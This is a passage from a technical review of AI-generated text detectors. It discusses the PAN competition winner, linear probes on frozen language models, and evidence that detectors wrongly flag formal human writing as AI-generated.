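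Ensembles had middling results as a group. The six teams that the organisers describe as combining several classifiers finished 3rd, 10th, 13th, 16th, 18th and 19th. The best of these ensembles, by Liu and colleagues, paired a fine-tuned Qwen model with ModernBERT, a recent successor to BERT. It scored 0.928 with a false positive rate of 0.5%.

The false positive rates in the ranking are averages over the seven subsets that contain human writing, and one of these, ELOQUENT, has only 22 human texts. One mistake there adds 1/22 ÷ 7, or 0.65 percentage points, to the average. Macko's 0.6% could therefore come from a single flagged text, and one more could account for the gap between 0.6% and Bucharest's 1.1%. These rates are good evidence that both detectors rarely flag the kinds of human writing in PAN, but the difference is too small to tell which detector flags it less often.

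### The winning detector

Dominik Macko of the Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies in Slovakia chose not to use an ensemble. His detector uses one model, Qwen3-14B, which has 14 billion weights. He kept the base model frozen, compressed to save memory, and trained only LoRA adapters and a classification head. If Macko kept the settings from his team's earlier work, the adapters contain roughly 250 million trainable numbers, more than twice as many as BERT has weights. Tomihari and Sato's analysis suggests that adapters can change a model's features much as full fine-tuning does, so this frozen base offers less protection than Bucharest's fully frozen encoder.

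Macko added two things to ordinary fine-tuning. First, in a random tenth of the AI texts in the training data, he replaced about 5% of characters with lookalikes, such as a Cyrillic "а" for a Latin "a", and inserted invisible characters at a similar rate. A reader would barely notice these edits, but they completely change some of the tokens the model receives.

Second, he used outside texts to decide which version of the model to keep. A model passes through many versions during training, and developers usually save the one that does best on held-back texts from the same dataset. Macko instead used MIX2k, a collection of 1,000 human and 1,000 AI texts sampled from 18 other datasets, with seven languages and about 75 generators. The model never trained on these texts. They served only to choose between versions, so Macko could put PAN's own validation texts into the training data. (For the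 same reason, his final detector has no fair validation score in the table above.)

The outside texts had already influenced his choice of base model. These are overall scores after ordinary fine-tuning on PAN's training data, with the final detector in the last row:

| | PAN validation | MIX2k |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.9996 | 0.538 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.9996 | 0.497 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.9994 | 0.632 |
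| Qwen3-4B | 0.9991 | 0.514 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.9981 | 0.588 |
| Final detector | – | 0.696 |

Qwen3-8B tied for first among the five on PAN's validation texts but was the worst of them on outside texts. The Dublin and Bucharest teams had mainly near-perfect validation scores like these to guide them. Dublin also tested on outside texts, but its best ensemble was barely ahead there.

The right-hand column also shows that the winner's success was narrow. On MIX2k, the final detector was 70% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy and F1 together imply that it caught about 61% of the AI texts and flagged about 21% of the human ones. With ordinary fine-tuning, the same base model caught about 44% of the AI texts and flagged about 14% of the human ones, so Macko's additions helped it catch more AI texts partly by making it flag more human ones. The detector might do a little worse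 on new texts, because Macko used these same 2,000 texts to choose the final version.

### "Remarkable consistency"

Bevendorff and colleagues plotted each detector's scores on the eleven subsets and noted the winner's "remarkable consistency across all data subsets". Most other systems scored only 0.7 to 0.8 on the ELOQUENT texts, which lowered their averages, but Macko's system did well there too.

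Near the top of a scale, though, a high average guarantees consistency. Scores can't exceed 1, so eleven scores that average 0.989 fall short of perfect by only 0.12 in total. Even if one subset accounted for all of that, it would score about 0.88 and the spread would be only 0.035. Dublin's average of 0.891 means a total shortfall of 1.2, which allows a much larger spread. The consistency of Macko's winning detector therefore mostly reflects its high average, whereas the Utrecht ensemble gave up average accuracy in Dutch to become more consistent.

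The detector also looks much less steady when the texts are grouped by disguise. It missed 42% of the texts the organisers paraphrased with DIPPER, but the other six disguises had no effect on it. If their miss rates are counted as zero, the standard deviation across all seven is about 15 points. This weakness barely affects the overall ranking. Paraphrased texts make up all of one subset, which has 100 novel passages, and part of others. Missing 42% of that subset would have added 3.8 points to the average miss rate, but the average was only 1.8%, so most of the failures must have been on paraphrased essays.

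It is unclear how much the 42% matters in practice. DIPPER often produced long runs of spaces and punctuation, and sometimes what looked like random tokens, even after the organisers cleaned up some of the output. They advise treating the result with caution. Few people would hand in such text, and a detector that labels it human may still catch competent paraphrases. The prompt to write like a seven-year-old is a more serious problem for the other systems, because it produces readable text with no extra software. Many detectors misclassified this text as human, and the ten best did so even more often than the rest. The organisers suspect that the better systems had fitted PAN's training texts too closely.

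### What made it steady

Macko didn't have the labels for the official test, so he couldn't measure each ingredient's effect by removing one at a time. The organisers credit training on altered characters and selection on outside data for his result. The altered characters can't have contributed much directly. Only one set of ELOQUENT texts, 22 in all, used lookalike letters, and missing all 22 would have lowered a detector's final C@1 by about 0.7 points, while Macko led every other entry by at least 8. Training on altered text may have had a wider benefit, perhaps by discouraging the model from relying on exact wording, but nobody has tested this on PAN's data.

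Earlier work gives better evidence about the other ingredients. Macko, Moro and Srba (2025), in *Increasing the Robustness of the Fine-tuned Multilingual Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, trained the same encoder, a multilingual DeBERTa, on two versions of a dataset of news and social media posts. The richer version added more human texts, as well as AI news that had gone through paraphrasing, back-translation or an automated attack. They also trained larger models on the richer version and used MIX2k to choose which version of each to keep. The table gives AUROC on two familiar and two unfamiliar test sets, with the spread calculated from the four scores:

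| | News (familiar) | Social media (familiar) | MIX (unfamiliar) | SemEval (unfamiliar) | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, plain data | 0.994 | 0.975 | 0.550 | 0.831 | 0.18 |
| DeBERTa, richer data | 0.996 | 0.954 | 0.667 | 0.867 | 0.13 |
| Gemma-2-9B, richer data | 0.991 | 0.956 | 0.890 | 0.945 | 0.04 |

Richer data lowered DeBERTa's score on social media posts by 2 points but raised its worst score by 12. Replacing DeBERTa with the much larger Gemma raised the worst score by another 22 points and narrowed the spread more than the richer data had. MIX is the larger collection that MIX2k comes from, so the scores on it may be slightly too high. The order is the same on SemEval, a dataset from a 2024 competition.

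The team fully fine-tuned its smaller models. For those above 2 billion weights, it froze the base and trained adapters. Gemma therefore differs from DeBERTa in training method as well as size, and the table alone can't show whether freezing helped. Other results from the same experiment suggest that freezing wasn't the main cause of the difference in scores. Among the fully fine-tuned models, moving from Qwen2-0.5B to Qwen2-1.5B raised AUROC from 0.650 to 0.759 on MIX and from 0.843 to 0.939 on SemEval. Yi-1.5-6B, which had a frozen base, scored higher than Qwen2-1.5B on MIX (0.817) but lower on SemEval (0.892). A larger or better pre-trained model seems to help under either method.

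In PAN's second task, Macko used a similar design without the outside texts or the altered characters. Detectors had to sort texts into six kinds of human and AI collaboration, such as human writing polished by a model. Macko's detector was a Qwen3-4B with adapters. Because the rules prohibited outside data, he used part of PAN's own data to choose which version to submit. It came first again, with an average recall of 64% against 62% for the runner-up. But its accuracy ranged from 40% to 97% across nine source datasets, with a spread of 19 points, about the same as the runner-up's. Six-way sorting is a harder problem, and the datasets contain different mixtures of the six kinds, so some of that variation doesn't come from the detector. Still, using a frozen base with adapters was evidently not enough to make the results consistent.

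In *Interpretable Predictability-Based AI Text Detection* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter version of the single-model design, retrained on AuTexTification, lost to an ensemble built on measured features of the text. Macko probably succeeded at PAN mainly by starting from a strong base model and using texts from outside the competition to choose between versions, and an ensemble's designer could do both.

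## Linear classifiers on fully frozen language models

Quaremba and colleagues run each text through a frozen copy of Meta's Llama-3-8B and fit linear probes to the vectors it produces. They train only about 3,200 parameters, all outside the model, whereas Macko's winning detector trained roughly 250 million in adapters on its frozen base model. In 16 tests on unfamiliar text, the probes' AUROC averaged 0.93, compared with 0.84 for a fine-tuned RoBERTa, and varied less from test to test. This is good evidence that a detector on a frozen encoder can be more accurate and more consistent than a fine-tuned one, although some of the gap may come from Llama's size (8 billion parameters).

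### From hidden states to a score

Each of Llama-3-8B's 32 layers produces 4,096 numbers per token, called the hidden state. The team keeps only the last token's hidden state, written *h*ₗ for layer *l*.

The next step compresses the 4,096 numbers to 100. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the training texts' vectors differ most, without using the labels. If *m*ₗ is the average training vector and *P*ₗ is a table holding the top 100 directions, the compressed vector is

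*z*ₗ = *P*ₗ(*h*ₗ − *m*ₗ)

A logistic regression then learns 100 weights *w*ₗ for each layer, using the same kind of penalty on large weights as the Utrecht ensemble. Dividing the weights by their length ‖*w*ₗ‖ (the square root of the sum of their squares) gives a direction *v*ₗ, and the score of a new text is its position along that direction:

*v*ₗ = *w*ₗ / ‖*w*ₗ‖, *s*ₗ = *v*ₗ · *z*ₗ

The dot product multiplies matching numbers and adds the products. With two dimensions instead of 100, a text at (3, 1) and a direction of (0.6, 0.8) give a score of 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6.

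The averaged version of the detector takes the mean of the 32 layer scores, while the joined version fits a single probe to all 32 compressed vectors, which contain 3,200 numbers in total. Both versions leave the probe's constant term out of the score, so the score has no built-in threshold. This doesn't affect AUROC.

The team tested several of these choices on Wikipedia text. Using the mean over all tokens instead of the last token lowered the averaged version's AUROC by 2 to 16 points. Skipping the compression raised the averaged version's AUROC by about 1 point and the joined version's by 1 to 3 points, so compression saves memory but slightly lowers AUROC on difficult texts.

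### Sixteen settings

The tests use four benchmarks, with four settings from each:

- DetectRL supplies four genres: scientific abstracts, Reddit stories, Yelp reviews and news.
- MultiSocial, which Macko, Kopal and colleagues (2024), in *MultiSocial*, built from social media posts in 22 languages, supplies English, German, Russian and Chinese.
- RAID supplies text from four generators: Cohere, GPT-4, Llama and Mistral models.
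- TSM-Bench supplies four Wikipedia editing tasks.

The Wikipedia tasks are the hardest. *TSM-Bench* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2026) based them on surveys of how editors use language models. A model writes a section's opening paragraph, continues a paragraph that a person began, summarises an article, or rewrites a biased passage in neutral language. The model works from detailed instructions and source material, so its text resembles human writing more closely than an article written from a title alone does. Continued paragraphs also mix human and AI sentences.

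Each setting has 1,500 training texts and 500 test texts, half of them AI-written. The team compared the probes with 16 other detectors on familiar text, meaning test texts from the setting used for training. For unfamiliar text, they trained on one setting and tested on the other three in the same benchmark. They reported this second comparison for only four rivals, which they describe as the strongest:

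- RoBERTa is the only one of the four with a fine-tuned encoder. For social media posts, the team used XLM-RoBERTa instead.
- TextFluoroscopy picks one middle layer of a frozen model and trains a nonlinear classifier on it.
- BiScope trains a classifier on measures of how well a frozen model's predictions match each token and the one before it.
- RepreGuard looks for the main direction in which a frozen model's vectors for human and AI text differ.

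The table gives AUROC, with averages and spreads calculated from the team's scores.

| | Average, familiar text | Average, unfamiliar text | Spread, unfamiliar text | Worst setting, unfamiliar text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probes on each layer, averaged | 0.968 | 0.933 | 0.054 | 0.809 (continued paragraphs) |
| One probe on joined layers | 0.964 | 0.916 | 0.061 | 0.794 (continued paragraphs) |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.920 | 0.838 | 0.089 | 0.639 (Chinese) |
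| TextFluoroscopy | 0.820 | 0.777 | 0.179 | 0.405 (opening paragraphs) |
| BiScope | 0.861 | 0.774 | 0.131 | 0.517 (Chinese) |
| RepreGuard | 0.741 | 0.595 | 0.106 | 0.487 (neutral rewrites) |

The averaged probes have the highest average score, the smallest spread and the highest minimum score. Their consistency doesn't come with lower average accuracy, as it does for the Utrecht ensemble in Dutch. Their scores also drop less on unfamiliar text, by about 4 points compared with 8 for RoBERTa.

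Every score for unfamiliar text in the table is an average over three training sets, so the worst individual scores are lower than the table shows. For example, the joined probe averages 0.804 on Chinese, but the team reports that it failed to transfer from Russian to Chinese.

### How large the lead is

The paper's abstract reports an improvement of 11 AUROC points on unfamiliar text, which is close to the largest gain in any setting, 11.9 points on opening paragraphs. The averaged probes' mean lead over the best of the four rivals in each setting is 5.7 points. The lead is about 10 points on the Wikipedia tasks but only about 2 on RAID, where the rivals already do well.

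Some of the omitted detectors would have narrowed the lead further. Binoculars never trains on labelled text, so its scores are the same whichever setting the other detectors train on. It averages 0.79, higher than three of the four rivals in the table, and on Cohere's text it beat the averaged probes by 0.931 to 0.927. RADAR, a detector trained against a paraphrasing model, scored 0.998 on news, where the probes scored 0.944 after training on other genres. RADAR probably didn't train on the news texts either, since its scores of about 0.33 in Russian and Chinese suggest that the team used the published English detector unchanged. It averages only 0.72 over all 16 settings, so it can't replace the probes, but its news score shows that they are not the best choice for every genre.

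The scores of two competing detectors also need correcting. All 16 of RepreGuard's AUROC scores on familiar text are whole multiples of 1/500, as accuracies on 500 texts would be. AUROC compares 62,500 pairs of texts, so it is very unlikely to produce 16 such round values. The team probably calculated AUROC from RepreGuard's yes-or-no verdicts, which hides how well it ranks texts. TextFluoroscopy scored 0.28 on Wikipedia summaries even after training on them. That is well below the 0.5 expected from chance, so something probably went wrong in training.

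Leaving out the Wikipedia tasks makes the comparison fairer to TextFluoroscopy. Over the other 12 settings, it averages 0.875 with a spread of 0.055, while RoBERTa averages 0.854 with a spread of 0.092. The averaged probes reach 0.946 with a spread of 0.043. TextFluoroscopy and the probes use the same frozen Llama model, so the 7-point gap between them comes from the choice of layers, tokens and head.

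### Freezing or a larger model

The comparison with RoBERTa varies both model size and fine-tuning. RoBERTa has about a sixtieth as many weights as Llama-3-8B, and the team fine-tuned RoBERTa but not Llama. RoBERTa's training was also short, with only about 94 weight updates from two passes through 1,500 texts in batches of 32.

Tests with other encoders suggest that model size doesn't fully explain the probes' lead. On familiar Wikipedia text, averaged probes on Qwen-0.6B (0.6 billion weights) had an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.85 for fine-tuned RoBERTa. Qwen-0.6B is still about five times as large as RoBERTa, but this size gap is much smaller than in the earlier comparison, and the probes keep most of their lead. The team didn't repeat this test on unfamiliar text. In *Amplifying, Not Learning*, Smirnov (2026) trained probes and fine-tuned detectors on the same data, and fine-tuning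 did better on four of five architectures.

Using a better encoder helped more than choosing between averaging and joining. Replacing Llama-3-8B with Qwen-32B raised the averaged probes' score on neutral rewrites, their worst familiar setting, from 0.896 to 0.944.

### Averaging layers or joining them

On familiar text, the two versions are half a point apart, so the joined probe gains nothing from being able to weight the layers. On unfamiliar text, averaging does better in all 16 settings, by a mean of 1.7 points and by 6.5 on Chinese.

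A likely reason is the number of weights each probe has to learn from 1,500 texts. Each single-layer probe has 100 weights, while the joined probe has 3,200, more than the number of training texts. The joined probe can therefore fit combinations of layers that happen to work in one genre or language. Averaging avoids this because it doesn't learn how to combine the layers.

A weak member also does little harm to this ensemble, because it is only one of 32. On the Wikipedia tasks, a probe on the first layer alone scored between 0.54 and 0.63, barely better than guessing. Being able to discount a failed encoder probably mattered more in Utrecht's ensemble, which is much smaller.

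These results don't establish that an ensemble of layers beats one well-chosen layer. The averaged probes scored 4 to 8 points higher than a probe on the last layer alone, but the last layer is a poor choice. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), which studied probes on a different task, the best single layer was 64% to 80% of the way through the model at all seven model sizes. Quaremba and colleagues left out a linear probe on a single middle layer because TextFluoroscopy already selects one. But TextFluoroscopy also uses a nonlinear head, so its lower score doesn't show how much averaging helps. The Bucharest team at PAN took its vector from the last layer, which may have lowered its accuracy.

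### How many labelled texts a probe needs

A probe has so few weights that it can be trained on a small number of examples. Quaremba and colleagues tested progressively smaller training samples on one setting from each benchmark. The probes came close to their best AUROC with fewer than 100 labelled texts, while RoBERTa needed many more. Someone building a detector for one newspaper or school could label 100 texts by hand.

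In the main version of this experiment, the team calculated the PCA directions from all 1,500 training texts, so a probe with 10 labels still benefited from the other 1,490 texts. Repeating the experiment without compression gave the same pattern, so the extra texts don't explain it. However, every test used familiar text. A hundred labelled reviews may be enough to detect AI-generated reviews but not AI-generated news. Smirnov's results are more encouraging on this point, since a frozen probe with about 25 labelled texts per class reached an AUROC of 0.89 on unfamiliar generators.

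Simple choices also work best with few labels. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, the last token was the best input with 100 labels, but a learned weighting of the last several tokens did better with 10,000.

### Variation between training samples

A detector's results can also vary depending on which texts happened to be in the training sample. Quaremba and colleagues repeated the small-sample experiment with different random seeds and found much less variation for the probes than for RoBERTa or RepreGuard, though they show this variation only in a graph.

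Liang and Li (2026), in *Steer-to-Detect*, give figures for a related design. They keep all of Llama-3.1-8B's weights frozen but add a learned vector to the hidden states at one middle layer:

new hidden state = old hidden state + *u*

Training adjusts *u* to move human and AI texts further apart in the later layers. The detector scores a text by its position along the line between the two groups' average directions. Liang and Li trained it on 512 pairs of human and AI texts from one generator, tested it on three others, and repeated this with five random training samples. The next table covers the 12 combinations in which the test generator was not used in training. Its averages, spreads and mean margins are calculated from their results, with spreads and margins in percentage points.

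| AI texts caught at 1% false positives | Average | Spread across combinations | Worst combination | Mean margin across training samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steer-to-Detect | 95.7% | 5 | 83.0% | ±0.7 |
| RepreGuard | 89.0% | 11 | 70.4% | ±0.5 |
| RoBERTa-Large, fine-tuned | 69.3% | 33 | 14.0% | ±1.0 |

For all three detectors, results depend far less on the training sample than on which generators produced the training and test texts. Retraining RoBERTa on new texts from the same generator typically changed its result by about a point, while its results across generator pairs ranged from 14% to nearly 100%. The frozen design can be more sensitive to its training sample than RoBERTa. When both were trained on ChatGPT text and tested on Claude Instant text, the margin across training samples was 3.8 points for Steer-to-Detect and 1.6 for RoBERTa.

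RoBERTa's average is low mainly because of one training source. After training on Claude Instant, it detected only 14% to 27% of the other generators' texts. After training on Google's PaLM, it detected at least 99.7% of them, including 99.7% of Claude Instant's, compared with 94.5% for Steer-to-Detect. Freezing the encoder seems to help more when the training source is poor than when it is good. The four generators are all from 2023, and RoBERTa-Large is again much smaller than the frozen model.

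### Why a direction might carry over

Quaremba and colleagues offer two observations to explain the transfer. First, AI texts occupy a narrower region of the model's vector space than human texts do. One of their measures is anisotropy, the share of all variation that lies along the single strongest direction:

anisotropy = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …)

Each σ² is proportional to the variation along one direction. If three directions had σ² values of 6, 3 and 1, the anisotropy would be 0.6. AI text has higher anisotropy than human text in most middle and later layers. Three other measures, which estimate how many independent directions the vectors use, are lower for AI text.

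This difference alone can't explain a linear probe's success. Suppose that AI texts form a small round cluster at the centre of a larger round cluster of human texts. Along any straight line, an AI text is equally likely to lie to the left or right of a human one, so a linear probe would have an AUROC of 0.5. For a linear probe to work, the two clusters also need different centres, and in the team's plots they visibly do have different centres from about the sixth layer onwards.

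For the second observation, which explains more, the team compared the directions that probes had learned in different settings, using the cosine of the angle between them (1 means the same direction, 0 means right angles). In the 16th layer, directions were very similar within a benchmark and moderately similar between benchmarks. A probe trained on reviews also works on news, as expected if it finds nearly the same direction as a probe trained on news.

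Similarity within a benchmark could also come from shared quirks. For example, RAID's four settings use the same mixture of genres and disguises but differ in the generator. Similarity between benchmarks is better evidence of a common signal, but the team reports no results for probes trained on one benchmark and tested on another. The Wikipedia tasks would be a demanding test of such transfer, because detectors fine-tuned on AI articles written from generic prompts failed to transfer to them, although transfer worked in the opposite direction.

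Earlier work supports the idea that some directions carry over to unfamiliar text and others hurt detection. In *Robust AI-Generated Text Detection by Restricted Embeddings*, Kuznetsov, Tulchinskii and colleagues (2024) removed parts of BERT and RoBERTa vectors that reflected genre-specific features. In the best cases, this raised average scores on unfamiliar text by 14% for BERT and 9% for RoBERTa.

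The team also found that nonlinear heads did worse than linear ones, and interprets this as a sign that the boundary between human and AI text is nearly flat. Overfitting could produce the same result, because a flexible head trained on 1,500 texts can more easily learn their quirks. But *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* reports that even with a million labels, a nonlinear head changed AUROC by only −0.001 on average, with a margin of 0.011. Although that was on another task, it makes a linear head look like a reasonable default.

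### Thresholds and false positives

The 16-setting comparison reports only AUROC, so you can't tell from it how many people a probe would wrongly accuse. If human and AI scores followed bell curves of equal width, a probe with an AUROC of 0.933 would catch about 42% of AI texts at a 1% false positive rate. The actual rate could be higher or lower. In *Beyond Surface Cues*, Kim and Lee (2026) tested RepreGuard on Korean essays, abstracts and editorials after evening out differences in length and punctuation. Its AUROC on fully AI-written text was 0.847, and it caught 43% of those texts at a 1% false positive rate. It caught 11% of human texts that a model had revised.

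Even those figures, like Liang and Li's, assume that someone resets the threshold for each kind of text. RepreGuard's results in the probe experiment, if they come from yes-or-no verdicts, hint at what can happen without that adjustment. The verdicts were 90% to 98% accurate on familiar DetectRL genres but only 52% to 77% accurate on unfamiliar ones. The probes' higher AUROC doesn't rule out a similar drop, as Baidya and colleagues' results with DeBERTa showed.

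Quaremba and colleagues did convert the probes' scores into verdicts in one small experiment, labelling texts as human, AI-edited or AI-generated. The probes were about 85% accurate on 200 texts, compared with 65% for RoBERTa. The team chose the two thresholds on another 200 texts from the same collection, so this test doesn't cover unfamiliar writing either. They also tested the probes against paraphrases and altered spellings, and most of the trained detectors scored close to 1. But they had trained them on texts with the same kinds of alteration, so the results don't show how well the probes handle unfamiliar rewording. Steer-to-Detect's results suggest that rewording is a harder problem, since polishing the AI texts with a language model cut the share it caught at 1% false positives from 97% to 24%.

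The benchmarks sort human texts by genre, language or task, and the team doesn't break down false positives by type of writer. A shared direction could separate AI text from most human text but still misclassify some people's ordinary writing as AI-generated. Smirnov argues that this happens to people who write formally.

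## The cost of the shared signal: formal human writing flagged as AI

According to Smirnov, detectors recognise text from unseen generators mainly by how predictable it is, a property the encoder already represents before anyone trains it to detect AI. Careful formal prose by people is also predictable, so detectors flag it too. In one test, a threshold that flagged 1% of informal human text flagged 40% of formal student essays. There is good evidence that success on new generators and false flags on formal writing occur together, but Smirnov's claim that no available method separates them is broader than the tests behind it.

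### A signal that exists before training

A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. The usual measure of predictability is the average surprise over a text's *N* tokens:

average surprise = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

Four tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 have an average surprise of 1.04. Lower values mean more predictable text. Perplexity is *e* raised to this average. At matched length, 74% to 98% of the text from 2025 commercial models had lower perplexity than the median professional human text.

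Smirnov's term for the encoder's internal version of this property is "typicality". To locate it in a frozen encoder, Smirnov averaged the vectors of AI texts, averaged those of human texts, and took the direction from the human average to the AI one. A fine-tuned detector then splits into an inherited part, which lies along the frozen encoder's direction, and a remainder at right angles to it, which fine-tuning added. The main detector uses ELECTRA, another relative of BERT:

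| | AUROC on unseen generators |
|---|---|
| Inherited part | 0.72–0.86 |
| Remainder from fine-tuning | 0.55–0.60 |
| Whole detector | 0.844 |

The remainder is only a little better than guessing, so nearly all of the detector's success on new generators comes from the inherited part.

To test whether typicality is responsible, Smirnov compared only AI and human texts with similar internal typicality. AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.58 on unseen generators but stayed at 0.99 on familiar text. Smirnov also changed typicality directly by generating text at a higher temperature, a setting that makes a model choose less likely words. The detector then labeled as human 86 of 100 AI texts that it had previously caught.

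However, matching the texts on predictability under a separate language model lowered AUROC only from 0.85 to 0.83. The signal is therefore a predictability-related direction inside the encoder, and Smirnov warns against treating the detector as a perplexity meter. This makes the theory harder to test from outside, because a text's perplexity under another model can't confirm or refute it.

The split also appears in Python code and in Chinese, where the inherited part scored 0.825 and the remainder 0.648. But the matching test did not replicate in either. Detectors could still recognise the new generators through several other cues, so there is less reason outside English prose to think that typicality is the only cue that carries over.

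### Frozen against fine-tuned detectors

Smirnov's most striking comparison in favour of freezing may not show that freezing helps a detector generalise to new generators. A probe trained on about 25 texts per class reached an AUROC of 0.893 on the held-out generators, compared with 0.831 for a detector fine-tuned on about 30,000 texts. But an appendix describes the probe's examples as "target labels", which suggests that they came from the same generators as the test texts. If so, the probe had already been trained on text from those generators, and the result mainly shows that a developer can adapt a probe to a new generator with few examples.

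Without such examples, the frozen probe scored 0.752, 8 points below the fine-tuned detector. Its margin over guessing was 0.252, which is 76% of the fine-tuned detector's 0.331. Smirnov acknowledges that full fine-tuning did better on four of five architectures when both methods trained on the same data.

This seems to contradict Quaremba and colleagues, whose probes beat a fine-tuned RoBERTa on unfamiliar text, but the two studies made different comparisons. Smirnov compared frozen and fine-tuned versions of the same encoder. Quaremba and colleagues compared a frozen model with a far smaller RoBERTa, which they fine-tuned on a small training set. A frozen model is probably the better choice when it is much larger than the model that would be fine-tuned or when labels are scarce, but neither study shows that freezing is better with the same encoder and plenty of data. Quaremba and colleagues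 also caution that they haven't established a universal direction for AI text, since vectors like theirs contain many possible confounding factors.

Fine-tuning can also add something that transfers to unfamiliar text, contrary to the strongest version of Smirnov's argument. On text from 2025 commercial models, the raw typicality direction did not beat the fine-tuned detector in any of 27 comparisons. Its AUROC for separating that text from *New York Times* journalism was between 0.25 and 0.50, so it mostly ranked the journalism as more AI-like than the AI text. Macko and colleagues found that a multilingual DeBERTa trained on plain data caught none of the unfamiliar AI texts at a 5% false positive rate. The same encoder trained on their richer data caught almost 70% of the unfamiliar AI texts in the SemEval set. Pre-training was identical, so the difference came from the training data.

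*Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* offers a rival account, linking a detector's accuracy on new text to shifts in more ordinary features of language, such as verb tense and pronoun use. Typicality may partly summarize many such features, or the two explanations may apply to different detectors.

The frozen probe is worse than the fine-tuned detector for people who write formally. With few labels, it reached an AUROC of 0.91 across generators, compared with 0.83 for fine-tuning. But it scored only 0.74 at separating AI text from formal student essays, while the fine-tuned detector scored 0.97. Quaremba and colleagues may have seen the same weakness when their joined-layer probe transferred poorly to news. They attribute the poor transfer to overfitting to formal writing style.

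### Why the threshold changes the harm so much

The same ELECTRA detector flagged anywhere from 5.5% to 69% of formal human writing, depending on how Smirnov set the threshold. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the scores of each kind of text follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Informal human texts average 0, formal ones 2.1, AI texts from new generators 2.9, and AI texts from familiar generators 5. With these averages, picked to fit Smirnov's results, the rates are as follows:

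| Threshold set to | Formal writing flagged, Smirnov | Formal writing flagged, example | Informal writing flagged, example | New AI caught, example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag 1% of informal human text | 40% | 41% | 1% | 72% |
| Catch 90% of familiar AI text | 5.5% | 5% | under 0.1% | 21% |
| Catch 90% of new AI text | 69% | 68% | 5% | 90% |

A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of informal human texts but 41% of formal ones, because the average formal text scores only slightly below it. Familiar AI text scores so much higher that the developer can raise the threshold to 3.72 and still catch 90% of it. That threshold avoids flagging most formal human texts, but it also misses four-fifths of the new AI text. The developer would have to lower the threshold to 1.62 to catch 90% of the new AI text, and the average formal human text scores higher than that.

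In this example, a random text from a new generator scores higher than a random formal human text only 71% of the time. Moving the threshold can't fix this, because it changes how many texts the detector flags but not how it ranks them. The AUROC for new AI text against informal writing would still be 0.98, so a benchmark with only informal human texts wouldn't reveal the problem.

Smirnov's 69% false positive rate applies to formal human writing from different sources than the training data. When the formal writing came from the same domain as the training data, catching 90% of new AI text meant wrongly flagging 13% of it. Much of the harm therefore occurs when both the human writing and the AI text differ from the training data.

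Thresholds also fail to transfer in other languages. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), a study of Kazakh, a fine-tuned multilingual DeBERTa had an AUROC of 0.998 on familiar text. Its ranking remained accurate on unseen human writing, but at the default threshold of 0.5 it flagged 7.6% of human test passages and 10.3% of human web text as AI.

### Whether any method removes the harm

Smirnov tried six families of remedies on three encoder architectures and concluded that none removes the harm while preserving detection of new generators. Some methods erased the typicality direction from the encoder's vectors. The detectors could still identify text from new generators, but formal essays remained at risk of being flagged. With one erasure method, LEACE, the share of formal essays flagged rose by 11 percentage points at a threshold that caught 90% of familiar AI text.

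Other methods penalised the detector during training for relying on typicality. These did reduce detection, in one case from 0.76 to 0.16. Smirnov attributes the failure of a simpler penalty to the fact that it removed the link between typicality and score within each group of writers, when the harm comes from the difference between groups. With that link removed, a detector could still give every formal essay a high score.

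Training methods that reward consistent performance across generators didn't help either. On Smirnov's account, they can't be expected to help, because typicality is the signal that stays consistent across generators.

#### The ensembles Smirnov tried

The main text states that "no ensemble escapes", but the appendix describes only two, which stack the scores of eight detectors using logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees. At a threshold that caught 90% of familiar AI text, they flagged 19.8% and 17.8% of formal human texts, respectively, compared with 7.6% for the best single detector.

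Logistic regression could have given all its weight to that best detector, so its poor result shows that a stack trained for detection can learn to flag formal human writing as AI. Other ways of weighting the eight detectors might avoid this. Smirnov did not report a plain average or an ensemble that joins the encoders' vectors, so these results don't directly cover designs like Utrecht's.

Smirnov also argues that the eight detectors share one axis, because a single component accounts for 32% of the variation in their scores, where unrelated scores would give 12.5%. If every pair of detectors had the same correlation *r*, that share would be

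(1 + 7*r*) / 8

and 32% would imply a correlation of only about 0.22. The detectors have something in common, but this figure leaves plenty of room for them to make different mistakes.

#### A frontier with a corner removed

Smirnov's survey of 56 deployed detectors found a rank correlation of −0.85 between fairness to formal writers and detection across generators. The plot leaves out 20 detectors that did badly on both, which strengthens the correlation. If half of all detectors were fair and half detected well, with no relation between the two, removing the quarter that failed at both would produce a correlation of −0.5.

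No detector in the survey was both fair and general by Smirnov's cut-offs. However, one from the company Fakespot had a cross-generator AUROC of 0.995 and a fairness score of 0.4955, so a fairness cut-off slightly below the required 0.5 would have produced a counterexample. Among eight detectors tested separately, the four strongest flagged 71% to 98% of formal essays at a 5% false positive rate on informal text, while the other four flagged 2% to 12%. This supports a trade-off, though it comes from only eight detectors.

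#### The exceptions

Two detectors that never train on labelled text, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, did not score formal human writing above informal human writing. Smirnov explains this with the ratio that an ideal detector would calculate:

evidence for AI = probability that an AI would write the text / probability that a person would write it

If an AI and a person would each use a stock phrase in an essay with probability 0.02, the ratio of the AI probability to the human probability is 1, and the phrase is no evidence either way. A detector that considers only predictability leaves out the denominator, the human probability, and treats the phrase as typical of AI. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT include a correction that roughly substitutes for the denominator. When Smirnov restored the denominator in steps, the excess flagging of formal writers gradually disappeared.

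Smirnov counts this as part of the trade-off, arguing that such detectors give up performance on new generators. Yet the paper reports that the probe trained on 25 texts per class only "matches" them on the held-out generators, where the probe beat the fine-tuned detector. On those generators, at least, they seem to detect AI text well while treating formal writers fairly. They do worse on other texts. *On the Generalizability of AI-Generated Text Detection*, a University of Waterloo thesis, reports that Binoculars fails on newer OpenAI and Anthropic models.

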